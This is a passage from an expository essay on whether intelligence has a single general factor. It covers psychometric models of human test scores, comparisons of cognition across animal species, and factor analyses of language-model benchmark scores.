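| Number series and digit span | .7 × .5 = .35 | 1,225 | .35 |
| Mental rotation and digit span | .6 × .5 = .30 | 900 | .30 |

A single factor in the data therefore doesn't show a single cause. *Measuring mental capacity* fits Thomson's model to test scores and concludes that it and the single-factor model are statistically indistinguishable but have radically different implications for how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) agrees that correlations alone can't separate the two, and tentatively suggests looking at the geometry of the scores. With one factor and four tests, people's expected scores must all lie along one line in a four-dimensional space, but Thomson's model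 doesn't require this.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson's model restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. He notes that Thomson said he was not committed to the model as an accurate account of how the mind physically works. Tredoux's argument is reasonable if the aim is to rank people. Someone whose 10,000 processes are strong on average will tend to do well on every test, and a psychologist could call that average *g*. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to know what intelligence consists of, because Spearman's model has a single general ingredient and Thomson's has thousands of small ones.

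### Thurstone and the problem of rotation

Cyril Burt, another English psychologist, soon collected more scores and found that some pairs of tests correlated more strongly than Spearman's one-factor model allowed. For example, vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more with each other than either does with mental rotation. Such clusters require additional factors, called group factors.

In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone dropped the general factor and proposed separate primary mental abilities. *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* lists them as verbal comprehension, verbal fluency, numerical ability, perceptual speed, inductive reasoning, memory and spatial visualisation. The list looks like an early inventory of cognitive elements. However, the data didn't determine Thurstone's choice of factors.

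Suppose two verbal tests correlate .52 with each other, two spatial tests also correlate .52 with each other, and every verbal test correlates .20 with every spatial one. Two factors can explain this in more than one way:

| Test | General factor | Verbal against spatial | Verbal factor | Spatial factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | .60 | .40 | .71 | .14 |
| Reading | .60 | .40 | .71 | .14 |
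| Mental rotation | .60 | −.40 | .14 | .71 |
| Map reading | .60 | −.40 | .14 | .71 |

Multiplying two tests' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives their correlation. With the general factor and the contrast between verbal and spatial skill, the correlation is .36 + .16 = .52 for vocabulary and reading, and .36 − .16 = .20 for vocabulary and mental rotation. The verbal and spatial factors give the same correlations, apart from rounding, so the two solutions fit equally well even though only one has a general factor.

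The change from one pair of factors to the other is a *rotation*. It is like turning the grid on a map by 45 degrees, which gives every town new coordinates but doesn't change the distances between them. Thurstone preferred the rotation that gave each test a high loading on as few factors as possible and a loading near zero on the rest. This makes the factors easier to name, but it doesn't make them real parts of the mind.

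Thurstone first kept his factors uncorrelated but later accepted that they had to correlate. In the example, a verbal and a spatial factor that correlate .38 can reproduce the whole table, even if no test loads on both. Another psychologist can then add a general factor above them to explain that correlation. Kovacs and Conway point out that a model with a general factor at the top is a restricted version of one with freely correlated factors. The freer model therefore fits whenever the restricted one does, but it does not explain why the factors correlate.

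Most psychologists settled on a hierarchy of abilities. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model combines work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn with a large survey of earlier factor studies by John Carroll. It has three levels, or strata, with *g* at the top and many narrow abilities at the bottom. *Cognitive Abilities and School Achievement* describes eight to ten broad abilities in the middle, including fluid reasoning, crystallised knowledge, quantitative knowledge, visual–spatial ability, auditory processing and short-term memory. Other psychologists divided abilities much more finely, and J. P. Guilford arrived at 150.

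The CHC model is a good way to organise test scores, but its categories may not correspond to cognitive operations. Kovacs and Conway give the example of a series that begins 2, 4, 8, where the possible answers are 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people think of 16 first, then have to suppress it and look for another rule. If the gaps grow by two, for example, the answer is 14. Psychologists classify this item as numerical reasoning and puzzles about patterns of shapes as figural reasoning, but both may depend on suppressing an obvious answer and finding a general rule. Sorting abilities by test content could miss an operation that the tests share.

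### Gardner's multiple intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner went further than Thurstone and argued that people have several separate intelligences. His list includes linguistic, logical–mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal and intrapersonal intelligence (understanding oneself).

His theory is popular with teachers, but *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* calls it disputed because there is little substantive evidence for it. Tests of independent intelligences shouldn't correlate, but language, reasoning and spatial skill are among the abilities that correlate most reliably. In the Scottish sample, vocabulary correlated .45 with arranging blocks to match a design. Spearman's data also count against a separate musical intelligence, because his schoolchildren's results in music correlated .63 with classics and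 .51 with mathematics.

Some social abilities are more distinct. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* tested 253 people on detecting, perceiving and remembering faces and on recognising expressions. The face factor had a loading of .49 on *g*, so the two shared 24% of their variance. A person's general score would be a poor guide to how well they recognise faces, though the two are clearly related. Standard tests rarely cover bodily skill or self-knowledge, so there is less evidence about whether these are separate.

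Abilities can depend on different parts of the brain and still correlate from person to person. A brain injury may impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, or the reverse, but this shows only that the brain can lose one without the other, so it doesn't support Gardner. Similarly, a car's brakes and headlights can fail separately, yet a survey of cars would probably find that those with good brakes tend to have good headlights, because some owners look after their cars better than others.

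### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and his colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, based on models of ecosystems. In their theory, called mutualism, abilities start out independent and become correlated because growth in one helps others grow. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated explanations, and better reasoning helps her work out what new words mean.

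van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, give the equation:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j

- xᵢ is the child's current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ sets the speed of growth.
- Kᵢ is the level that the ability would reach without help from others. It depends on genes and environment.
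- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

The first term of the equation describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its limit, Kᵢ. The second term adds the extra growth that other abilities produce. Growth stops when xᵢ equals Kᵢ plus the sum of Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Suppose vocabulary and reasoning each help the other with a strength of 0.2. Ann's limit for both is 10, so she ends up with 12.5 in both. Ben's limit is also 10 for reasoning but 14.8 for vocabulary, so he ends up with 13.5 in reasoning and 17.5 in vocabulary. He reasons better than Ann only because he knows more words. If the two limits varied independently and by the same amount across many children, the final abilities would correlate about .38.

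Mutualism needs no general cause, yet when all interactions are equal it implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Unlike the one-factor model, it requires an improvement in one ability to produce later improvements in others, and it implies that correlations should build up during childhood. Gilles Gignac objected that *g* is already stable from the age of three, but Van der Maas and Kan replied that the main premise of his criticism was wrong. Mutualism also has to explain why training in one skill rarely improves unrelated ones. Van der Maas and colleagues say that it can, because weak and scattered interactions are enough to make test scores correlate.

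### Tests that use overlapping processes

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's, but the overlap between tests is not random. They propose that most mental tests require executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, as well as processes specific to one domain, such as spatial or verbal skill. In their account, different tests use different combinations of executive processes, and the general factor arises because so many tests use some of them.

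The theory has a formula for the chance that a person answers an item correctly:

P(correct) = the product, over every domain d that the item involves, of L(Σ a(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's strength in one process, b is the item's difficulty in that domain, and a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak performers. The sum covers the processes within the domain, and L(z) = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ) converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. The model adds processes within a domain, so a strong verbal process can make up for a weak one, but verbal skill can't make up for a failure of attention because the model multiplies across domains.

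For example, suppose Clara has a 90% chance of handling the verbal part of a question, and Dan has a 50% chance. If each has a 90% chance of meeting its executive demands, Clara will answer correctly 81% of the time and Dan 45%. If each has only a 30% chance, the figures drop to 27% and 15%. The gap shrinks from 36 points to 12, so verbal skill makes much less difference.

Process overlap theory therefore predicts that test scores will correlate more strongly when people find the executive demands hard. As predicted, *g* accounts for more of the variation in groups with lower average ability, though van der Maas and colleagues say mutualism can also explain this. Unlike mutualism, process overlap theory predicts that adding executive demands to a test is enough to raise its correlation with unrelated tests, without any growth in ability. For example, repeating digits backwards has a higher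 loading on *g* than repeating them in order. The theory also explains why people's slowest reaction times correlate with *g* almost twice as strongly as their fastest, since slow responses often come from lapses of attention.

Kovacs and Conway also show why a factor is a poor guide to the parts of a mind. Some reasoning puzzles use coloured shapes, so solving them requires colour vision. Among people with normal sight, colour vision doesn't explain who does better, because everyone has enough of it. If a psychologist gave the puzzles to people whose colour vision varied, it could become a major source of differences in their scores. The mental process would be the same in both groups, but only the second group's scores would produce a factor for it. The last survivor of a meteor strike on Earth would still be able to think but would have no *g*, because *g* describes differences between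 people.

### The case for a single cause

Defenders of *g* have more evidence than the positive manifold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the evidence as convergent. Kovacs and Conway themselves accept that the general factors from different sets of tests are virtually equivalent if each set is diverse enough. This agreement is some evidence that *g* is more than a summary of whichever tests someone chose. But Thomson's model also predicts it, because two large and varied sets of tests would each draw on most of the same processes.

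*g* also predicts educational attainment, job performance, income, health and lifespan. That makes it worth measuring, but a number can predict outcomes without representing a single underlying thing. Kovacs and Conway compare *g* to socioeconomic status, which combines measures such as income and education. Temperature is different, van der Maas and colleagues explain, because it exists independently of thermometers and causes all their readings.

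Genetic research examines causes more directly. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* studied a genetic version of *g*, which represents the genetic influences shared by seven cognitive traits. Of 20 other traits, including health conditions, 15 were significantly associated with it. But a single general factor could not fully explain the associations with five traits, including educational attainment and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Shared genes are compatible with a single cause, but they could also affect many separate processes.

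Arthur Jensen, one of the leading defenders of *g*, denied that it was a mental process. He suggested that it reflects a property that affects every process, such as the speed of mental operations. Some critics instead treat *g* as an ability that people use whenever they think. Brain damage is strong evidence against that view, because it can impair vocabulary and spare mental rotation, which couldn't happen if both skills relied on one ability. The same evidence is consistent with Jensen's view, since damage to one process can impair one skill even if a shared property affects them all. Researchers have not identified this property. The condition of the brain's white matter, which connects its regions, is a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10% of the variation in *g*.

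The British neuroscientist John Duncan looked for a common cause in the brain regions that are active during many demanding tasks. These regions lie mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes, at the front and upper back of the brain. In his experiments on goal neglect, people watched two streams of letters and digits and read aloud only the letters on one side. Near the end of each trial, a plus sign meant they should watch the right side and a minus sign meant the left. Some people failed to switch even though they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. Almost everyone with a fluid IQ below 85 made this error, and hardly anyone with one above 100 did. People who made the error performed normally if the experimenters pointed out their mistakes after each trial.

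These results link performance on a broad range of tests to the control of attention, but they don't show whether one control system is responsible or several. The brain evidence doesn't settle this either. Intelligence tests often activate frontal and parietal regions, but a large review found no area active in every study, and the brain areas that correlate with *g* depend partly on which tests researchers use. According to the Illinois News Bureau, Barbey and Anderson compared several theories, including Duncan's and process overlap theory, and found that brain-wide connections predicted intelligence best. Their own theory predicted this result, so an independent replication would be valuable.

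The rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century, known as the Flynn effect, is harder to reconcile with a single cause. Scores on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about patterns, rose by as much as 15 points per generation, while scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only two or three points in half a century. *To g or Not to g?* found that gains among children aged 7 to 15 also varied between parts of a test, and that a single factor may not fully capture them. If the gains were in specific abilities, as defenders of *g* can argue, then people can become much better at tests that have high loadings on *g* without a matching rise in *g* itself.

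### Recent tests of the explanations

Researchers can test mutualism by measuring the same children repeatedly. In 2026, Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times on fluid intelligence and on associative learning, the ability to connect pieces of information. They concluded that each ability helped the other grow.

Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) disputed this in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*. They couldn't obtain the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five statistical models to them. In the type of model Ren and colleagues had used, better learning predicted later gains in fluid intelligence, but the effect of fluid intelligence on later gains in learning was not statistically significant. Two models that reversed the order of time suggested that the abilities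 held each other back, and another showed no effect. A model with no direct influence between the abilities also fitted very well. These results don't refute mutualism, but the correlations from Ren and colleagues' study can't confirm it either.

Fiedler, Barton and Kipman (2025), in *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement*, followed German children through four years of primary school. Cognitive ability had small to moderate effects on mathematics results a year later. The reverse effects were smaller and fell below the study's threshold for practical importance, so Fiedler and colleagues concluded that the influence ran mainly from cognitive ability to mathematics. But including the reverse effects significantly improved the model's fit, and mutualism requires only weak interactions. Of the 1,726 children who started the study, only 366 had complete data,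 and they may not have been typical.

Experiments on attention give some support to process overlap theory. Li and Birney (2026), in *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together*, varied how many relations people had to combine in a task and how much they had to control their attention. They conclude that these two abilities are crucial to fluid intelligence in combination but not alone. This fits a theory with several executive processes better than a theory with one. Lee and Engle (2026), in *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, reviewed a wider range of research and argue that attention control explains much of why working memory predicts other abilities. They give one kind of control a larger role than Kovacs and Conway do, though they find that its importance varies across domains.

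*Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the differences between children also describe how each child develops. One of its four studies tested children aged 6 to 13 three times, a year apart. The correlations among abilities were very stable, but the children who improved across many abilities in the first year were not the same ones who did so in the second. In another study, children aged 5 to 7 had 30 sessions of attention training. Their abilities were much less closely linked within each child over time than between children. Two of the studies had only two real rounds of testing and added computer-generated results, so their findings about long-term development are less secure.

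Demetriou and colleagues conclude that *g* is only very weakly related to the processes that drive a child's development. This fits poorly with the idea that one growing capacity improves all the others, and it also limits how strong the links proposed by mutualism can be. Van der Maas and colleagues think that a general cause, overlapping processes and mutualism may all contribute to *g*. In that case, *g* could remain a useful scale for comparing people even if no single part of the mind corresponds to it.

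## Comparing the minds of different species

The general factor describes how people differ from one another, so it can't show where a crow or an octopus would rank in intelligence. A scale for all animals needs separate evidence, and for a long time psychologists based theirs on a mistaken view of evolution.

### A tree instead of a ladder

Aristotle arranged nature on a scale that rose from rocks through plants and animals to humans. Psychologists kept a version of it, called the phylogenetic scale, well into the twentieth century. In 1958 the American psychologist Harry Harlow expected animals' success on learning problems to roughly match their positions on this scale. In the 1960s M. E. Bitterman found that turtles behaved like fish on visual problems but showed more advanced behaviour on spatial ones. This looks like a difference in ability profiles, but he described it as advanced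 behaviour appearing lower on the scale for spatial problems than for visual ones.

In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected to arranging living species in a single sequence, because living species aren't one another's ancestors. Dewey (2007) illustrates the point in a psychology textbook with the sequence rat, cat, monkey, human. No cat descended from a rat, and the four lineages have evolved separately for millions of years. There is therefore no reason to expect their abilities to form a smooth progression, in which a slightly cleverer rat would think like a cat and a clever monkey like a dull human.

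Kelly makes a similar point with Hillis's disk, which has all living species on its rim. In The Technium essay he then writes, "Likewise, there is no ladder of intelligence". That doesn't follow, because species that have been evolving for the same length of time can still differ in ability. Mice and blue whales have had equally long to evolve since their last common ancestor, and we can still rank them by weight. Several branches of the tree could have independently gained more of the same mental capacity, as several have gained size. In a reply to Campbell and Hodos, Gary Greenberg of Wichita State University defended a modified scale on which animals occupy different levels of organisation.

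At the other extreme, the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that nonhuman vertebrates don't differ in intelligence at all, in kind or amount. Kelly dismisses that possibility in a sentence, on the grounds that zoologists have found remarkable differences in how animals think. Macphail's answer to such findings was that an animal may fail a test because it doesn't see the signal, can't work the lever or doesn't want the food. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* looks back on 30 years of research and concludes that his hypothesis may be less implausible than it first seemed. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* accepts the criticism that, without an agreed definition of intelligence, neither Macphail nor his opponents can justifiably say whether species differ in how much of it they have. It recommends comparing specific capacities instead.

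### Birds that hide their food

Memory for hidden food is one such capacity. In *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition*, Balda and Kamil compare four members of the crow family from the mountains of northern Arizona. Clark's nutcrackers and pinyon jays depend heavily on buried pine seeds to survive the winter and breed. Western scrub jays and Mexican jays live lower down, where winters are milder, and depend less on buried seeds. Balda and Kamil predicted that the more dependent species would have better spatial memory.

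In one experiment, birds buried seeds in sand-filled holes in the floor of a room and came back a week later, after the researchers had swept away all signs of digging. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays dug in the right holes more often than scrub jays. *Long-term spatial memory in four seed-caching corvid species* (Bednekoff, Balda and colleagues, 1997) extended the wait to as much as 250 days. All four species averaged fewer than the 2.5 errors per seed expected from guessing, and nutcrackers and pinyon jays again made fewer errors than the other two.

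To check whether these results meant only that nutcrackers are cleverer in general, or calmer in a laboratory, Balda and Kamil's team gave all four species two almost identical tests. In the first, a red or green spot appeared on a screen, and after a delay the bird had to peck the other colour. The delay grew by 0.1 seconds after each correct answer and shrank by 0.2 seconds after each error, so the length it reached measured the bird's memory. In the second, the same birds had to remember the spot's position instead of its colour. Nutcrackers far outperformed the three jays on position, but on colour they did no better than scrub jays, and pinyon and Mexican jays did best. Balda and Kamil conclude that general intelligence can't explain the nutcracker's advantage, because it would have produced the same order on both tests.

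None of the differences in colour memory was statistically significant, though. The experiment shows that a better memory for places need not bring a better memory for colours, but nutcrackers could still be at least as good as the jays on both tests. *A comparison of four corvid species* (Gould-Beierle, 2000), however, reports that pinyon jays and scrub jays did better than nutcrackers in a maze where the rewarded places changed from trial to trial. This result is awkward for Balda and Kamil too, because the maze also tested spatial memory. Either "spatial memory" covers several abilities, or the design of the test matters as much as the species.

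Populations of the same species can also differ in one ability but not another. The science journalist Susan Milius describes an experiment on black-capped chickadees from Alaska and from the milder lowlands of Colorado. After 45 days in the same laboratory, the Alaskan birds needed a quarter as many tries as the Colorado birds to find each hidden seed, but the two groups were about equal at learning which colour meant food. One critic pointed out that the groups may have differed in other ways besides food storing.

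*Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (Leadbeater and Thornton, 2025) describes a similar case in insects. *Heliconius* butterflies follow long routes between the flowers they feed on, and the brain structures they use for learning are much larger than those of related butterflies. They have a better long-term memory for sights than their relatives, but they are no better at learning smells. Different cells in these structures process sights and smells, so one ability can improve without the other.

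In the same collection of research, rhesus and Barbary macaques performed alike on a set of social tests, although rhesus macaques live in much more despotic groups. Kelly's claim that each species has its own unique combination of elements therefore goes further than the evidence supports. Some species have distinct profiles, but others may use much the same abilities in different ways.

### Kelly's squirrel

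Experiments on squirrels fall far short of supporting Kelly's claim that they remember thousands of acorns for years. In *Grey squirrels remember the locations of buried nuts*, Jacobs and Liman (1991) gave eight hand-raised squirrels about ten hazelnuts each to bury in an outdoor arena. While a squirrel was away, they replaced its nuts with fresh ones and buried the same number at sites that other squirrels had chosen. Each squirrel returned 2, 4 or 12 days after burying its nuts.

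After two days, squirrels dug up an average of 2.7 nuts from their own sites for every one from another squirrel's. The areas they searched held only 1.3 nuts at their own sites for every one at another's, so they remembered where their sites were. But each squirrel also found at least one nut at another's site, and Jacobs and Liman conclude that squirrels use smell as well as memory.

Even the longer estimates of squirrels' memory for buried nuts are about two months, far short of years. Wildlife Online's *Squirrel Food & Feeding* describes a study in which grey squirrels remembered 24 nuts for up to 62 days, but cautions that it involved only a handful of animals. In Popular Science's *How squirrels actually find all their buried nuts*, a researcher says that a squirrel's memory is excellent for about two weeks and can stay strong for up to two months.

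Clark's nutcracker would have been a better example. In a good year a single bird hides between 22,000 and 33,000 seeds. Balda and Kamil give the number of hiding places as more than 7,000, while Milius gives at most 2,500. Nutcrackers have remembered hiding places for 285 days in the laboratory, and scientists estimate that wild birds recover two-thirds of their seeds up to 13 months later. Milius gives only one comparison with people, a graduate student whom Balda asked to hide seeds. After 30 days the student found about half as many hiding places as a bird typically did. This is weak evidence for Kelly's claim that such a feat is beyond people, because it comes from one student, who didn't need the seeds to survive the winter.

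### Apes, children and students

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared profiles more directly by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. On physical problems, such as keeping track of hidden food or comparing quantities, children and chimpanzees each got about 68% right and orangutans about 59%. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that.

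If people were cleverer than apes by a fixed amount at everything, the children should have led on both halves of the tests, but they led only on the social half. Frans de Waal and other critics objected that human adults ran the tests, so the children dealt with their own species and the apes with another. That could have widened the gap on the social problems. The children's age also matters, since most of their mental development was still ahead of them.

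Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in the same year that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu could beat people at remembering numerals. Five numerals flashed on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and he had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals were visible for about a fifth of a second, he succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for university students. Results like this are behind Russell's remark that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people.

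But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task in 2009, and both reached his level. Ayumu was also the best of the chimpanzees tested, so his score is weak evidence about chimpanzees in general. His memory is remarkable, but the comparison doesn't show that chimpanzees have an ability people lack. Balda's student hadn't had extensive practice either.

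### Evidence for a common dimension

Other researchers have found that species that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled published experiments on 24 genera of nonhuman primates, covering nine kinds of test. Some genera did consistently better than others, and there was little sign that any genus excelled at one particular kind of test. In 2007 they compared this ranking with brain measurements. Absolute brain size predicted the ranking best, ahead of measures that adjust for body size.

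This is good evidence for a rough order among primates. Extending that order to all animals is harder, because primates have similar hands and eyes, and psychologists designed most of the tests to suit them.

Evan MacLean and colleagues made a wider comparison in 2014, with 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. They used two tests of self-control. In one, an animal finds food several times in the same container, then watches an experimenter move the food to another and has to resist going back to the first. In the other, the animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then has to do the same with a transparent tube instead of pushing at the food through the wall. Absolute brain size was again the best predictor of success.

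Results from birds soon contradicted this pattern. In 2016, Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the tube test to ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows. The ravens succeeded every time, the jackdaws 97% of the time and the crows 92%, matching great apes, which have much larger brains. In the same year, Sarah Jelbert and colleagues found that New Caledonian crows did much better on the container test if they had first practised following an experimenter's hand. A low score on that test may therefore show only that an animal isn't used to watching human hands.

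In 2017, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence and judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but warned that researchers still had to show that a general factor in animal test scores measured general intelligence. *In what sense are dogs special?* describes their work as part of a revival of ranking species on one scale, and declines to place dogs on one. It also rejects Macphail's view, and predicts that species will differ in ways that can be understood only by considering their ancestry and surroundings.

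Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, think the whole approach starts from human abilities and then looks for them in other animals. They note that some biologists have called crows "feathered apes", but nobody asks whether people are wingless crows. Their complaint about which abilities researchers choose to test is fair, but it doesn't explain why the primate genera that did well on some tests also did well on the rest.

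### Correlations within a species and between species

Two different findings can pass for evidence of general intelligence in animals. One is a positive manifold among individuals of the same species. The other is that species with high averages on one test tend to have high averages on others. Neither implies the other, as an invented example shows:

| Species | Three individuals (memory score, puzzle score) | Species average |
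|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 7), (2, 8), (3, 9) | (2, 8) |
| Q | (4, 4), (5, 5), (6, 6) | (5, 5) |
| R | (7, 1), (8, 2), (9, 3) | (8, 2) |

Within each species, individuals with better memories are also better at puzzles, with a correlation of 1, but the correlation across the three species' averages is −1. A researcher who tested only species P would find a general factor, while one who compared the averages would see a trade-off.

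Most of the animal evidence for a general factor comes from comparing individuals within a species. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes experiments in which mice took five learning tests. Their scores all correlated positively, and one factor accounted for 38% to 43% of the variation. *A Modular Mind?* gives a wider range for mice, 23% to 44%. According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, researchers have also reported such a factor in dogs, nonhuman primates and some birds, typically accounting for about 40% of the variation, much as in people. Song sparrows' scores, however, produced two factors.

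These figures don't put a mouse and a dog on the same scale. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that ability scores estimated from one population aren't properly comparable with another's, even if both take the same tests. The factors can also differ. When Herrmann and colleagues analysed individual differences in their 2007 tests, they found a factor for spatial skill in both chimpanzees and children. The chimpanzees had only one other factor, while the children had separate factors for physical and social problems.

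Differences between species can also have causes that hardly vary within a species. Every healthy nutcracker may have the brain structures that make it good at finding seeds. Like normal colour vision in Kovacs and Conway's puzzles, those structures would explain little of the difference between one nutcracker and another, but they could explain why nutcrackers are better at finding seeds than scrub jays are.

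Shared ancestry also complicates comparisons between species. Chimpanzees and gorillas may both have large brains and do well on tests because they inherited these traits from a common ancestor. Counting them as independent cases would make the link between brain size and test performance look better supported than it is, so researchers use the family tree to adjust for this. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* warns that correlations across primate species could still be spurious, and calls for detailed studies within single species. Such studies can show whether abilities vary together among individuals, but not what made the species different.

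### What a low score means

Motivation can produce both kinds of correlation. If the reward in every test is food, a hungry mouse may try harder at all of them, and the experimenter may mistake hunger for general ability. Leadbeater and Thornton mention that apparent differences in cognition may reflect hunger, among other things. Species also differ in how much they want a reward and how well they tolerate a cage. Balda and Kamil left Steller's jays out of their experiments because the birds do badly in captivity. A species that panicked in a laboratory would score lower on every test than one that settled in quickly, even if the two were equally intelligent.

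The paired tests of colour and position guard well against differences in hunger or nerves, which should affect both scores about equally. They are less useful for ruling out differences in the senses. A bird that saw positions on the screen clearly but colours poorly would do better on the position test, even with no difference in memory.

Barton and Barrett argue that researchers shouldn't try to remove such differences, because the senses and the control of movement are part of cognition. In their example, the first area of the cortex to process sight is 51% as large in macaques as in humans, but the later visual areas are only 14% as large. Those later areas are also involved in spatial attention, working memory and the handling of numbers, so there may be no boundary between seeing and thinking.

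If Barton and Barrett are right, researchers can still compare species on a particular achievement, such as finding buried seeds after a month, but they can't build a neutral set of tests for a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus. Touchscreen tests suit animals with good eyesight and a body part that can tap the screen, while a test that required echolocation would put the dolphin first.

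## One factor or several in the scores of language models

Language models avoid part of this problem because they can all answer the same written questions. Researchers have therefore checked their scores for the positive manifold and general factor that psychologists find in human test scores.

### Models as test-takers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For example, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval contains exercises in writing short computer programs. Researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then correlate the columns, much as Spearman correlated results in classics and French.

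The arithmetic is the same for language models as for schoolchildren, but developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, so newer models tend to score higher on everything. Suppose two old models score 20 and 40 on mathematics and 40 and 20 on coding, while two new ones score 70 and 90 on mathematics and 90 and 70 on coding. Within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding, a correlation of −1. Across all four models, the correlation is .72, so progress alone can produce a positive manifold.

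David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives two more reasons for caution. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, so scores may rise together because the same text helps with many tests. Laboratories also work to improve their results on the main benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. He also points out that models have a known size, the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the network, which strongly affects most of their scores and has no counterpart in people.

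### The first factor studies

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Scores on the tasks correlated .56 on average. Kearns reports that the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models. The comprehension factor correlated .70 with the logarithm of model size, so it may partly reflect size.

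David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample in 2024. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed the redundant ones, which left 591. They expected scores on the twelve tests to separate into abilities from the CHC model of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the scores didn't follow that pattern. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor covered reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Ilić and Gignac thought the general factor might reflect achievement, or accumulated knowledge, more than intelligence.

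### Nearly one dimension

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Most had gaps in their results, so his main analysis covers the 19 with scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions). All the correlations between these benchmarks were positive.

Krakauer used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. Unlike factors, its components also include variation specific to one test, so percentages from the two methods aren't strictly comparable. Each component's eigenvalue measures how much variation it captures, with one test's variation counted as 1. The five eigenvalues are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, so the first component captures about 90% of the variation in the five tests.

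A set of eigenvalues can be turned into a single figure, the effective dimensionality:

d = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

The value of d would be 25/5 = 5 if five components each captured one test's worth of variation, and 25/25 = 1 if one component captured all of it. Krakauer's eigenvalues give 5.03² / 20.39, or about 1.2, so the 19 models lie close to a single line. He also reports that as newer models join the sample, d rises to 1.9 on the same benchmarks. That can't be right for the full set, because a first component with 90% of the variation limits d to at most 1/0.9², or about 1.2.

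Some of this single dimension reflects when the models were released. When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend for release date from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77% and d rose to 1.6. The correlations all stayed positive, though their average fell from .82 to .71. Models therefore differ in overall performance even after allowing for their age. But shared training data, or overlapping processes of the kind Thomson proposed, could produce the same correlations without a single general ability.

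### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. On four benchmarks (without GPQA Diamond), the first component's share changed as follows:

| Release period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In his account, laboratories at first all built larger networks and trained them on more data. Their models then diverged as some developers concentrated on coding, outside tools or long chains of reasoning.

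The last figure is too weak to support this, because it comes from only four models. Krakauer says he couldn't test its significance. He shuffled the scores of the seven models from the middle period, which destroys any real correlation, and the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models, chance would produce a share that high more often.

The first component's share of the variance across all five benchmarks fell from 92% to 77%, which is better evidence because each of the first two periods has seven models with complete scores. Krakauer calls this a real divergence, arguing that too little time passes within a period for general progress to matter. But the first period lasted thirteen months, and MATH scores rose by about 34 points a year across his sample. Benchmarks also separate models less well as scores approach 100%, which can weaken correlations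 even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before. When Krakauer pooled all the models up to each date, the first component always explained at least 90% of the variance on the four benchmarks.

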